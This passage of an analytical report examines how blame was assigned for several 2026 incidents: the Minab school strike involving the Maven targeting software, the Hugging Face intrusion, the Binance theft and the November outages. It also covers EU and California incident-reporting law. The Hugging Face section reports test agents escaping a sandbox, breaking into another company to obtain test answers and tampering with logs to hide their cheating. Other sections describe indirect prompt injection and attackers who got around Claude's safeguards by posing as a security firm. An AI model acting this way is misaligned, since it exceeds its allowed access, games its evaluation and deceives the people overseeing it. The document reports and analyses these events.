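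Bloomberg's report came two days later. On 23 October, the retired general David Petraeus told a conference in India that he believed a person had made the final decision, with AI helping to find targets. This was his own assessment, made without the Pentagon's findings. In June, The Next Web had reported Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

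Congress had still not seen the report. Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth on 13 October for a release date, and Bloomberg reported two days later that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. By late November, according to Newsweek, the Pentagon had released nothing.

### The same report under different headlines

Editors who all relied on Bloomberg's article in September chose different causes to blame. A newsletter hostile to the Trump administration ran Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The Pentagon had not blamed AI. Its spokesperson had said only that the incident was still under investigation, and Erfan's own text lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts before AI.

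The Chinese portal 中华网 went further with an article titled *伊朗小学被炸是因为美军用了AI* ("Iranian school was bombed because the US military used AI"). But the text says the investigators found a series of small decisions and no single catastrophic one. It then describes an unrelated incident in which a report written with a chatbot's help almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

The Iranian state channel Press TV left AI out of its headline, *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike* (2026), and its summary stressed that American officials had known within hours that they were responsible. The Russian business daily Ведомости (2026) wrote of a "chain of errors", while the Russian military channel Звезда ran the headline *Bloomberg раскрыл роль ИИ в ударе США по школе в Иране* ("Bloomberg revealed AI's role in the US strike on a school in Iran"). The headline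 in the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026), which calls AI a villain "too", may be the closest to the reported findings.

National interest may explain some of these choices, since Iran's government would rather accuse American officials than American software. But the two Russian headlines point in different directions, and some editors probably just thought that AI would attract more readers. By November, Newsweek had run a headline about how AI had "betrayed" Trump's war, which presents the president as one of AI's victims.

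### Who gains from each story

The outdated database is the most comfortable explanation for the military. The official who defended the delay to CNN said that the failures went back years and involved many layers. That may well be true, and it also spreads the blame across several administrations and many little-known analysts. In Stone's terms, it is a story about a complex system, and individuals rarely have to resign when a failure is explained that way.

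Palantir benefits from it as well. According to Erfan, the company told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. If Palantir is right about its duties, those staff were relying on a check that nobody had promised. Palantir has since added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. This suggests that the check was feasible, but it doesn't prove the old version was defective, since companies often improve a product after an accident.

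The claim that a human made the decision protects AI companies from the charge that their software chose to bomb a school. Albergotti's version, in which AI would have caught the mistake, could even help those companies sell more AI. Hegseth's critics gain most from blaming the cuts to civilian protection, because he made those cuts himself, and recently. The war-crime finding supports the mission's call for compensation. It also helps Iran's government, but only partly, because the same report accuses that government of crimes against humanity.

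No named Pentagon official appears to have blamed Maven for the strike. The military had bought the system and was relying on it every day in an ongoing war. Publicly faulting it would also have raised the question of who had decided to trust it. Secrecy and delay, which are more ordinary ways to avoid blame, have served the Pentagon better so far.

### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite way of shielding an institution, in which a person takes the blame instead of the technology. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that when a highly automated system fails, the blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's cases, blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its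 makers.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators faulted the operators for misreading the state of the reactor. But a light on the control panel had led them to think a valve was shut, when the light showed only that the signal to shut it had been sent. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed sensors iced over, the autopilot switched off, and pilots who were used to automation had very little time to work out what was happening.

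At Minab, the likely candidate is whoever checked the target list. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers would normally have looked at the site again in the last day or two before the strike. If they had seen something odd, they could have asked for software to compare new satellite images with old ones. Nobody has established whether they did. The database listed the site as military and Maven had recommended it, so a reviewer had little reason to object and, with perhaps a few minutes to check, little chance of finding one.

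"A human made the final decision" is a poor answer, even if it is true, because it does not say which human. It could mean the reviewer or the commander who ignored the warnings about old intelligence, and the two had very different amounts of control. "Over-reliance on AI" is similarly unclear, since a headline writer can use it to blame the software and a disciplinary board can use it to blame a captain who trusted the software as everyone else did.

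If the studies of shared driving are a guide, the public would blame Palantir less for a strike that a human reviewer failed to stop than for one that nobody reviewed. Bertram Malle and colleagues tested a case much closer to Minab in *AI in the Sky* (2019). Their participants read about a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone deciding whether to fire a missile at a terrorist compound when a child might die. More than 80 per cent thought the strike should go ahead, whoever was deciding, but they blamed humans and machines differently. This was apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a military hierarchy that could justify the decision, and were less inclined to see a machine that way.

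This suggests that a chain of command can shield soldiers from some blame, though the imaginary pilot knew about the child, whereas the people who approved the Minab strike apparently had no such knowledge. It offers little evidence about the commanders at the top of the chain. It is also unclear whether they could reduce their own share of the blame by pointing to Maven, since in Joo's experiments such a shift appeared only when participants divided a fixed total.

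### Does naming the AI excuse the commanders?

Crootof wrote in April that if AI turned out to have played a part, people would be tempted to blame the technology. She thinks this would be a mistake, because the Pentagon chose how to select targets and abandoned practices designed to prevent this kind of error. An earlier case supports her view. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after the ship's combat system labelled it a fighter jet. The crew had data that contradicted the label but relied on the label anyway. The official investigation called the shootdown a "tragic and regrettable accident", and Crootof expects the Pentagon to describe the Minab strike in similar terms.

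Her warning is persuasive about responsibility. A targeting system cannot be court-martialled, and a general who could blame Maven's recommendation would have less reason to ask for better intelligence next time.

Leaving AI out of the explanation also has drawbacks, most of which Crootof's own article explains. People defer to a computer's conclusions even when their job is to check them. Software lets an operator attack more targets, so one bad record can do damage sooner and more often. It may also ease an operator's conscience by seeming to take over the hard part of the decision. An inquiry that found only "outdated intelligence" could end with a corrected database, without anyone having to ask whether Maven now leaves reviewers enough time to check a target properly.

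It is better to describe what Maven did and then name the people who decided to rely on it. This treats the software as a cause without blaming it, but it requires evidence that the public lacks. The Pentagon's report might show that Maven gave priority to a site that planners would otherwise have left for later. It might equally show that the base had been a first-day target for years and that Maven only repeated the list. In the second case, an account of the strike should mention the AI briefly and focus mostly on the commanders who bypassed the warnings.

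Central Command has already tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Some targeting experts want automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, The Decoder reports. Such a check might well have saved the children in Minab, whose school had its own website. But it would not bring back the civilian-harm specialists, and it would give hurried reviewers another automated system to trust.

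## Three digital failures of 2026: the Hugging Face intrusion, the Binance theft and the November outages

At Minab, the Maven software was one step between an old database record and a missile, and people still disagree about how much it mattered. Three computer system failures later in 2026 make AI's role easier to compare, because AI was more directly involved in some than in others. In July, AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face. In October, thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and hijacked one of its AI tools in the process. In November, a series of outages stopped flights, payments and email in the United States. The best evidence linking the outages to AI is that engineers were hurrying to fix flaws that AI had found.

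The harm was mostly to money, data and travel plans, so people argued about these events without the grief that followed Tumbler Ridge or Minab.

### Hugging Face: from an unknown attacker to OpenAI's own agents

Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an intruder had got into part of its internal systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), "an autonomous AI agent system" carried out the attack from start to finish. The company did not know who was running the agents or which model powered them. It guessed that the attacker had either defeated the safeguards on a commercial model or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without supervision. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, as any break-in victim might.

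Reports of the Hugging Face intrusion therefore mentioned AI before they named a culprit, the reverse of the order in the Florida and Tumbler Ridge shootings. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported on 20 July that very few earlier cyberattacks were known to have been led by an AI agent. Hugging Face's staff had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, a scale that suggested a machine had done the work but didn't show who owned it.

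The next day, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models had carried out the intrusion, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The company had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws, and had loosened their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated network, but they found a way out to the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

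The known damage was small. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and it found no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI added a week later that its agents had also got into four accounts on other services. According to TechSpot, the last recorded action against Hugging Face was on 13 July, so the public waited only eight days to learn whose agents they were.

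The number of agents involved became known only later. Early coverage described a single agent that had cheated on a test. In late August, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, published a 91-page report after six days of work on the incident, according to Platformer. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face.

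### Rogue, obedient or badly contained

Cameron (2026) wrote in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that the agent "ran amok" and freed itself from confinement. That description makes the agent an accidental cause in Stone's table, and the intrusion something that happened to OpenAI.

Scientific American published Cameron's article on 22 July and, on the same day, a second article that disputed the word. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quoted Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Woodward thought the agent had cheated but had not rebelled. In Stone's terms, this makes the agent a mechanical cause instead.

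Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defended calling the models' behaviour "rogue" because it went far beyond what OpenAI wanted. He did not mean that the models had developed malicious goals, but he said that breaking into another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

Woodward is right that the attack needed no malice, since a strong drive to score well would explain it. But "It did it" is still too generous. A student who burgles the examiner's house has done more than follow the instruction to pass. Painter's testimony two months later makes it harder to believe that the agents were simply obeying. Painter said they had spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs, and described the attack on Hugging Face as "just an offshoot" of that larger effort. Hiding the cheating may also have served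 the score, but nobody had asked the agents to do it.

Woodward himself thought OpenAI was "probably slightly reckless in some ways" to let the agent get so far. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Stokel-Walker that the test seemed "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". He concluded that OpenAI had previously had no system for checking an agent's whole sequence of actions, instead of judging each step alone, because it was only now announcing one. By September, Senator Josh Hawley, whose subcommittee later heard from Painter, had called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack By Rogue AI Agents*.

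Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, gave OpenAI a partial defence. He said that tests like this were "totally normal" and that companies had run them for years, but that the models' abilities had changed. He also thought OpenAI should probably have found a way to physically isolate the test from the outside world. American courts accept common practice as evidence that a company was careful, but not as proof. In a 1932 case, a court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without radios, although few other owners had fitted them.

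The rogue-agent and careless-company stories are compatible. The agents did something nobody wanted, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards and relied on a barrier that failed. People who had read about both the agents and the company would have little reason to blame only one, and participants in the bank experiments likewise put heavy blame on both.

Few cases, if any, have depended on AI as much as the Hugging Face intrusion. No human wanted to attack Hugging Face that week, so the attack would not have happened without the agents. By contrast, there would probably still have been an explosion in Las Vegas without Livelsberger's chatbot, and the Minab base would still have been on a target list without Maven. The AI label is accurate for the intrusion, as long as nobody uses it to excuse the people who set up the test.

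### What each party took from the intrusion

OpenAI titled its announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". A reader who saw only the title could easily miss whose models had caused the incident. OpenAI is franker in the text, where it describes in some detail what the models did. It also concludes that defenders need access to powerful AI models. OpenAI provides such access through a special programme, to which it had just admitted Hugging Face.

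Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI for its help. In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he said AI safety would be solved "in the open, collaboratively". His company hosts open models. Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, which sells infrastructure, told SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* that the incident was less about models going rogue than about the "infrastructure and controls around them". Both men may have been sincere, and Brandwine's point about barriers that an agent cannot override seems sound, but each saw the incident as a reason to want more of what his own company offered.

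Katie Paxton-Fear, who works for the security company Semgrep, told SC Media UK that the incident could push American policymakers towards broader restrictions on AI, especially as they were growing worried about open-weight models from China. Such a response would have had little to do with the facts, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were American and closed. Hugging Face's staff turned to a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack after commercial models' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the work.

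The main victim cooperated warmly with OpenAI, and the accusations came from others. On 29 September, an advocacy group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's law against unauthorised access to computers, Liu reported. The group wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, and is not asking for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". An article from the Office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, argued that a human who had done the same thing would face a felony charge. The comparison leaves out the problem of intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, pointed out at the Senate hearing that criminal statutes usually require proof of intent, and that the people here did not intend the crime.

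Much of this argument depended on OpenAI's decision to publish details of the incident. Platformer pointed out that no American rule required it to publish so much. If it had kept quiet, the public might still believe Hugging Face's first guess, that a criminal had obtained a model without safeguards, and would probably call the event a cyberattack. Common Dreams quoted two experts who objected that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

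The intrusion has already become a precedent. The Decoder reported that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. In September, Florida's lawyers cited escaped agents in a case about ChatGPT that had begun with a shooting. By December, the European Commission was planning investigations too.

### Binance: why North Korea stayed in the headline

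In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance. The FBI held North Korea responsible, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (The Record, 2026). TraderTraitor is American investigators' name for North Korean hackers who target cryptocurrency companies. Binance's own investigators described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, according to a November Futurism article.

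The name "AI theft" did not catch on, although the sum was enormous and AI had played a part. Ori Segal, a security executive, gave the best explanation in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, which The Jerusalem Post published in November. Segal argued that the only new element in the attack was the hijacked AI tool, which belonged to Binance rather than the attacker, and that the other steps needed no AI.

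The phrase "AI-enabled attack" covers two different situations. In the first, an AI gives the attacker uplift by helping to plan the attack or write code, and the obvious remedies concern the model's safeguards and who may use it. In the second, the victim's company uses an AI that has broad access to its systems. Anyone who gains control of the AI can use that access, so the remedy is to limit what the AI can access. One general method of taking control is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the AI will read. In testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), Google described constantly attacking its own Gemini models in this way to find weaknesses, and recommended several layers of protection because no single one is enough.

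Much of the rest of the Binance story resembled earlier thefts. In December 2024 the FBI and its partners blamed TraderTraitor for stealing $308 million from a Japanese exchange, DMM Bitcoin, after a hacker posed as a recruiter and sent a fake job test to an employee of another company. Two months later the FBI blamed the same hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. Reporters could therefore present the Binance theft as the latest in a series of North Korean thefts. American officials have also said for years that such thefts help pay for North Korea's weapons, which gives the state's role a consequence that the tool's role lacks.

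The state was also the only party that had clearly meant to do harm, which is usually enough to make it the cause under Hart and Honoré's rule. Blaming the state suited most of the people involved. It fit the FBI's job, which is to identify culprits. It was fairly comfortable for Binance, because few people expect a company to withstand a government that has planned for months. Blaming its own tool would lead to questions about who had connected the tool to what, though to its credit, Binance mentioned the tool anyway. Segal's industry sells protection against this kind of weakness, which is a reason to check his argument, but the argument holds up.

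It is hard to say how much the tool contributed. If it gave the thieves access they could not have got otherwise, it was necessary to the theft. But hackers robbed Bybit without such a tool, and a group that had already spent months on Binance might have found another way in. North Korea would be the right headline even if the tool turned out to matter a great deal, but that headline could obscure the warning to other companies that have given similar tools similar access.

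### The espionage campaign that put AI first

A year earlier, an attack by another state had received the opposite treatment. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it was confident worked for the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a few. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were running a legitimate test. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making a handful of decisions.

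In that case the attackers were the ones using AI. It did most of the work, which justifies giving it more prominence than Binance's tool. But its prominence also depended on who announced the attack, because each investigator emphasized what its own evidence showed best. An AI company discovered the campaign by monitoring its own product, so it knew far more about what Claude had done than about the people in charge, and it announced the event as a first for AI. In the Binance case, the FBI started with the people responsible.

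Ars Technica reported that outside researchers questioned Anthropic's account of how autonomous the attack had been, and Anthropic admitted that Claude had sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as a secret discovery. An AI company has mixed motives when it reports such an attack. The news is embarrassing because the company's safeguards failed, but it also advertises a powerful product and a vigilant security team.

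The AI label also did not stop people from blaming states. In Rev's transcript *Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, Representative Shri Thanedar began his opening statement with the cyberattacks that hostile nations had carried out for decades. A legislator who starts there will tend to see an AI tool as another weapon for those nations to use.

### November: six days of outages

No hostile state caused the November outages, although many people looked for one to blame. The first outage hit Microsoft on 11 or 12 November (reports differ). Its email service was down for nearly a day, leaving 450 million users without their inboxes, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues amid accelerated AI bug discovery*. On the 13th, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, halted departures nationwide for more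 than four hours, the longest such stop since September 2001. Airlines cancelled over 12,000 flights. JPMorgan Chase had trouble with payments on the 16th. The next day, Apple had an outage, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, lost an internal network for classified messages.

Matthews (2026), in *MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages*, quoted Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying there was "zero evidence" that the outages were connected. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said officials had looked carefully and were not treating them as a cyberattack.

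Many people did not believe it, including some of the president's supporters. Laura Loomer, a prominent supporter, called it "very clearly a coordinated cyber attack" without offering evidence. Hawley said if it was all coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world". Others saw a plot inside the government. *Wild Trump Blackout Conspiracy Explodes After Outage Chaos* (Forster, 2026) described theories that tied the outages to Project 2025, a conservative plan for remaking the federal government. *Bots Amplified Conspiracy Theories About Tech Outages* (Political Wire, 2026) quoted an Axios report on research that found automated accounts of unknown origin had helped spread talk of coordinated attacks and cover-ups.

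The suspicion was understandable. On the day of the bank's trouble, researchers discovered an attack on Optimizely, whose software runs on many large websites, and found malicious code in scripts associated with 178 organisations. Nobody has tied that attack to the outages, but a person reading the news that week would have seen reports of both. The following week, news broke that hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system, again with no known link to the outages, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

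### How AI became the chief suspect

On 16 or 17 November the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, became the AI theory's most senior advocate. Asked about the outages on Fox News, he said that an unnamed man in the technology industry had blamed "SI", short for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. The theory was that AI programs write and fix code faster than old systems can cope with. Edwards, in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*, quoted Mullin comparing this to changing one thing in a house, after which "everything else starts changing".

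The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, had already blamed the FAA's failure on the "incompetence" of a contractor, L3Harris, and said AI was not responsible. Tangermann (2026) noted in *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI* that two members of the same cabinet were offering different causes within days of each other. The FAA had begun using an AI tool to plan air routes just days before the failure, which gave some basis for suspecting AI, but no evidence has emerged that the tool was involved.

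Representative Ted Lieu responded to Mullin's remark by asking for "some facts before just saying stuff", although he could have used the remark to support the "kill switch" law his office had argued for after the Hugging Face intrusion.

Clayton described a better-supported link to AI. In October, security officials had issued an urgent alert about flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Clayton said that some systems did "not come back up" after organisations installed the fixes, and that this had happened at the NSA.

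| Outage | Cause given by the organisation or officials | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Two bugs in network software, including a defect in a fix begun in the summer | Microsoft denied that AI or agents were to blame, but did not explain what the fix was for |
| FAA | Data overload involving a router that L3Harris had supplied | A new AI routing tool fed suspicion, without evidence |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | Unnamed sources told Congress of hurried patches |
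| Apple | An internal update | None known |
| NSA | Scheduled maintenance | Clayton cited patches for flaws that AI had helped to find |

The NSA's outage is the only one that a named official has attributed to patches for flaws found by AI. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) repeats the same claim about the banks, which comes from anonymous sources in the Washington Sun. The FAA's router does not fit this explanation well, because installing new equipment is different from repairing a security flaw. The claim that AI-driven patches caused "most" of the failures also comes from the Washington Sun, and it goes further than the causes given for the individual outages.

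Those causes were ordinary. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, without an AI first finding a flaw. Experts interviewed in *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (Kitson, 2026) blamed ageing systems as well as the rush to protect them. Steven Jackson of Cornell University said the United States spends too little on upkeep because "it's hard to justify spending on something until it breaks". Analysts at the research firm Forrester pointed to everyone's dependence on a small number of cloud companies.

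Kalle Lyytinen, a professor at Case Western Reserve University, said AI could also lead to outages in another way, because companies are cutting the staff who maintain their systems and replacing some of them with AI that does not understand how the parts fit together. This could matter more in the long run than the patches do, but it has not been linked to any particular outage in November.

### One word for several theories

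By the middle of that week, "AI caused the outages" could mean at least four things. An AI system might have malfunctioned, or hackers might have used AI to attack. Companies might have replaced the people who knew how their systems worked. Or defenders might have used AI to find flaws and then broken something while fixing them. The fourth theory, if true, wouldn't support the other three, and it is nearly the opposite of the second because the defenders, not the attackers, would have been using AI.

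Some headlines made AI's role in the outages seem more certain or more direct than it was. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) implies that the claim is true, but Mullin, the homeland security chief, was passing on one man's guess. The page's second title, in which he "floats AI as the cause", is more careful. Tangermann's article on the banks and the NSA explains that organisations had overloaded their systems with updates against future attacks, but in its headline AI "caused" the outages. A reader who saw only the headline would probably imagine a malfunctioning AI. *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) avoids that by including the word "Indirectly".

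The word "bioterrorism" was similarly vague after the anthrax letters, so officials could keep an old explanation after the facts had changed. In November, people with incompatible theories could all believe that events had proved them right because "AI" was such a vague term.

The patching story also made the institutions that had failed look better, since an outage caused by careful work is less embarrassing than one caused by carelessness, even if the staff did exactly the same thing. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, said the evidence pointed towards "legitimate efforts to secure our systems". President Trump treated the outages as bad luck. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes him telling reporters "It's life". It also quotes the columnist John Herrman, who thought the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence" but expected such failures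 to become routine. In Stone's terms, Trump told a story of accident and Herrman told one about a complex system, and neither story requires anyone in particular to act.

### How remote can a cause be?

According to Clayton, AI helped find a flaw, programmers wrote a fix, officials told everyone to install it quickly, NSA staff did so, and some of the agency's machines failed to restart. Without the discovery, the network would probably have stayed up that day. But the same is true of the programmers' work, the alert and the invention of PHP, so the fact that AI's contribution was necessary is not enough reason to name AI in the headline.

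A simple check is to replace the AI with a person and see whether the story changes. People also find flaws in widely used software. In late 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported one in Log4j, a small piece of software inside a vast number of programs, and technicians around the world spent that December patching it. If a human had found the PHP flaws, the NSA would have installed the same repair and might well have lost the same network. If the Binance thieves had tricked a gullible human assistant with the same access, the theft would look much the same, although an AI tool may be easier to fool, or have access that no sensible company would give one person. The Hugging Face story does change. If hundreds of human testers had broken out of an exercise, attacked another company and hidden the evidence, that would be a criminal conspiracy, and OpenAI's account would make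 no sense.

This check works for single events but misses AI's effect on how many occur. AI models have found thousands of software flaws within a few months, Deutscher reported, and Clayton said that companies were now patching on a "much larger scale". If, to use invented figures, hurried patches used to cause ten serious outages a year and now cause thirty, AI would be responsible for about twenty of them, even though nobody could say which twenty. Epidemiologists reason in the same way about smoking and lung cancer. An accurate account of a decade of such failures might therefore have to begin with AI, even if an account of the NSA's bad day could leave it out.

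That also makes the NSA's phrase, "scheduled routine maintenance", misleading in a way, though it was probably true. If every organisation records such failures as maintenance, no one will notice that the maintenance has changed.

A label can also be judged by the remedy it suggests. People who hear that AI caused an outage will tend to want limits on AI. But if someone had stopped AI from searching for flaws in PHP, the flaws would still have been there, and an attacker's AI might have found them first. The NSA would have benefited from testing patches before installing them, updating a few machines at a time, and employing enough people who understand the old systems. AI companies could also help by spacing out the flaws they report, so that administrators don't receive thousands at once. Writing "AI-driven patches" instead of "AI outage" directs readers towards these measures. A label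 begins to mislead when the remedy it suggests would not have prevented the harm, and by that standard "AI outage" was already misleading within a week in the November case.

The label "AI disaster" fits the Hugging Face intrusion because better-behaved models, stronger barriers or a refusal to run such tests could each have stopped it, and all of these are measures about AI. The label only partly fits the Binance theft. Controls on AI tools inside companies might have helped, but they would do nothing about hackers who have robbed exchanges for years without such tools.

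The names people use now may not last. By early December the Hugging Face intrusion was less than five months old, and the outages less than four weeks. "Rogue AI" has caught on so far, and the Senate subcommittee used it in the title of its hearing despite Woodward's objection. The outages have no agreed name beyond "the outages", so people could redefine them after a later event. If an AI system does bring down an air traffic network, reporters may well list November 2026 as the first warning, regardless of the part the router in Arkansas played.

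| Question | Hugging Face, July | Binance, October | Outages, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which causes were available? | Agents that escaped, loosened safeguards, weak containment, a flaw at Hugging Face | North Korean hackers, sham interviews, the access that Binance gave its AI tool | Software bugs, a contractor's router, old systems, thin staffing, hurried patches for AI-found flaws |
| Who argued for each? | Reporters and safety researchers for rogue agents, Casper and Hawley for a careless company, Brandwine for weak infrastructure | The FBI for the state, Segal for the tool | Duffy for the contractor, Mullin for AI itself, Clayton and Warner for patches, Loomer for an attack |
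| When did the evidence arrive? | AI on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July, the number of agents in late August | State and tool both by the end of November | Most technical causes within a week, the purpose of Microsoft's fix still unknown |
| Which institution took the matter up? | Law enforcement, researchers whom OpenAI admitted, a Senate subcommittee, a California court | The FBI and Binance's own investigators | Each organisation for itself, while members of Congress asked for briefings |
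| Which label lasted? | "Rogue AI", so far | A North Korean theft, so far | "Tech outages", with AI as a frequent but disputed addition |

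## Legal definitions of an AI incident

California's AI safety law did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, even though AI's involvement was undisputed. State officials said the hack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argued that the intrusion was reportable under EU law but that future incidents might not be. OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some lawyers doubt the EU law covers tests like the one involved here at all, because it exempts research.

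Each law has its own test of what an AI must have done, and how much harm must have followed, for an event to count as an AI incident. If an event fails the test, companies do not have to tell the government about the AI's part in it.

### Europe: an AI system that goes wrong

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four kinds of harm: the death or serious injury of even one person, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

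The European Commission interprets the causal phrase broadly in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). An incident is a cause if, without it, the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred, or probably would not have. The incident can also cause harm through a person's actions, as when an AI misreads a scan and a doctor who relies on that reading gives the wrong treatment.

The phrase "in its concrete form" makes the test easier to meet than it sounds. If an AI advised an attacker on which evening to strike, the people killed that evening would have survived if not for that advice, even if the attacker would have killed others the next day.

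The draft also narrows the definition in two ways. It covers only a system's intended use and misuse that its provider could reasonably have foreseen. The AI must also malfunction, for example by failing to perform as its provider intended or promised. A chatbot that helps a poisoner has arguably malfunctioned if its developer trained it to refuse, but has arguably worked as designed if the developer never did. A developer that promises less may therefore have less to report.

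The draft guidance concerns *high-risk* AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in medicine, hiring and lending. Under Article 73 of the Act, the provider must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hamper a later inquiry into the causes. In 2025 the European Commission expected these rules to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since amended the Act.

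Article 55 of the Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, sets a different duty for companies like OpenAI that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to file.

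### California and New York: more than fifty victims

California's law, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), applies to *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main concept is "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion in property, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

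- given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The kinds of conduct listed in a definition can matter more than the size of the loss. Losses from the Binance theft were about six times the required amount, but the thieves were directing the AI tool they had hijacked. Even if the tool ran on a frontier model, it would be hard to argue that it had acted without human oversight or escaped by itself.

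Developers have to report "critical safety incidents", which include any harm that results when a catastrophic risk comes true. They also include even a single death or injury that results from losing control of a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

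That last category comes closest to the Hugging Face intrusion, since OpenAI's agents had interfered with logs to hide their cheating. But someone would have to show that the agents' behaviour had made a catastrophe more likely, not just a break-in.

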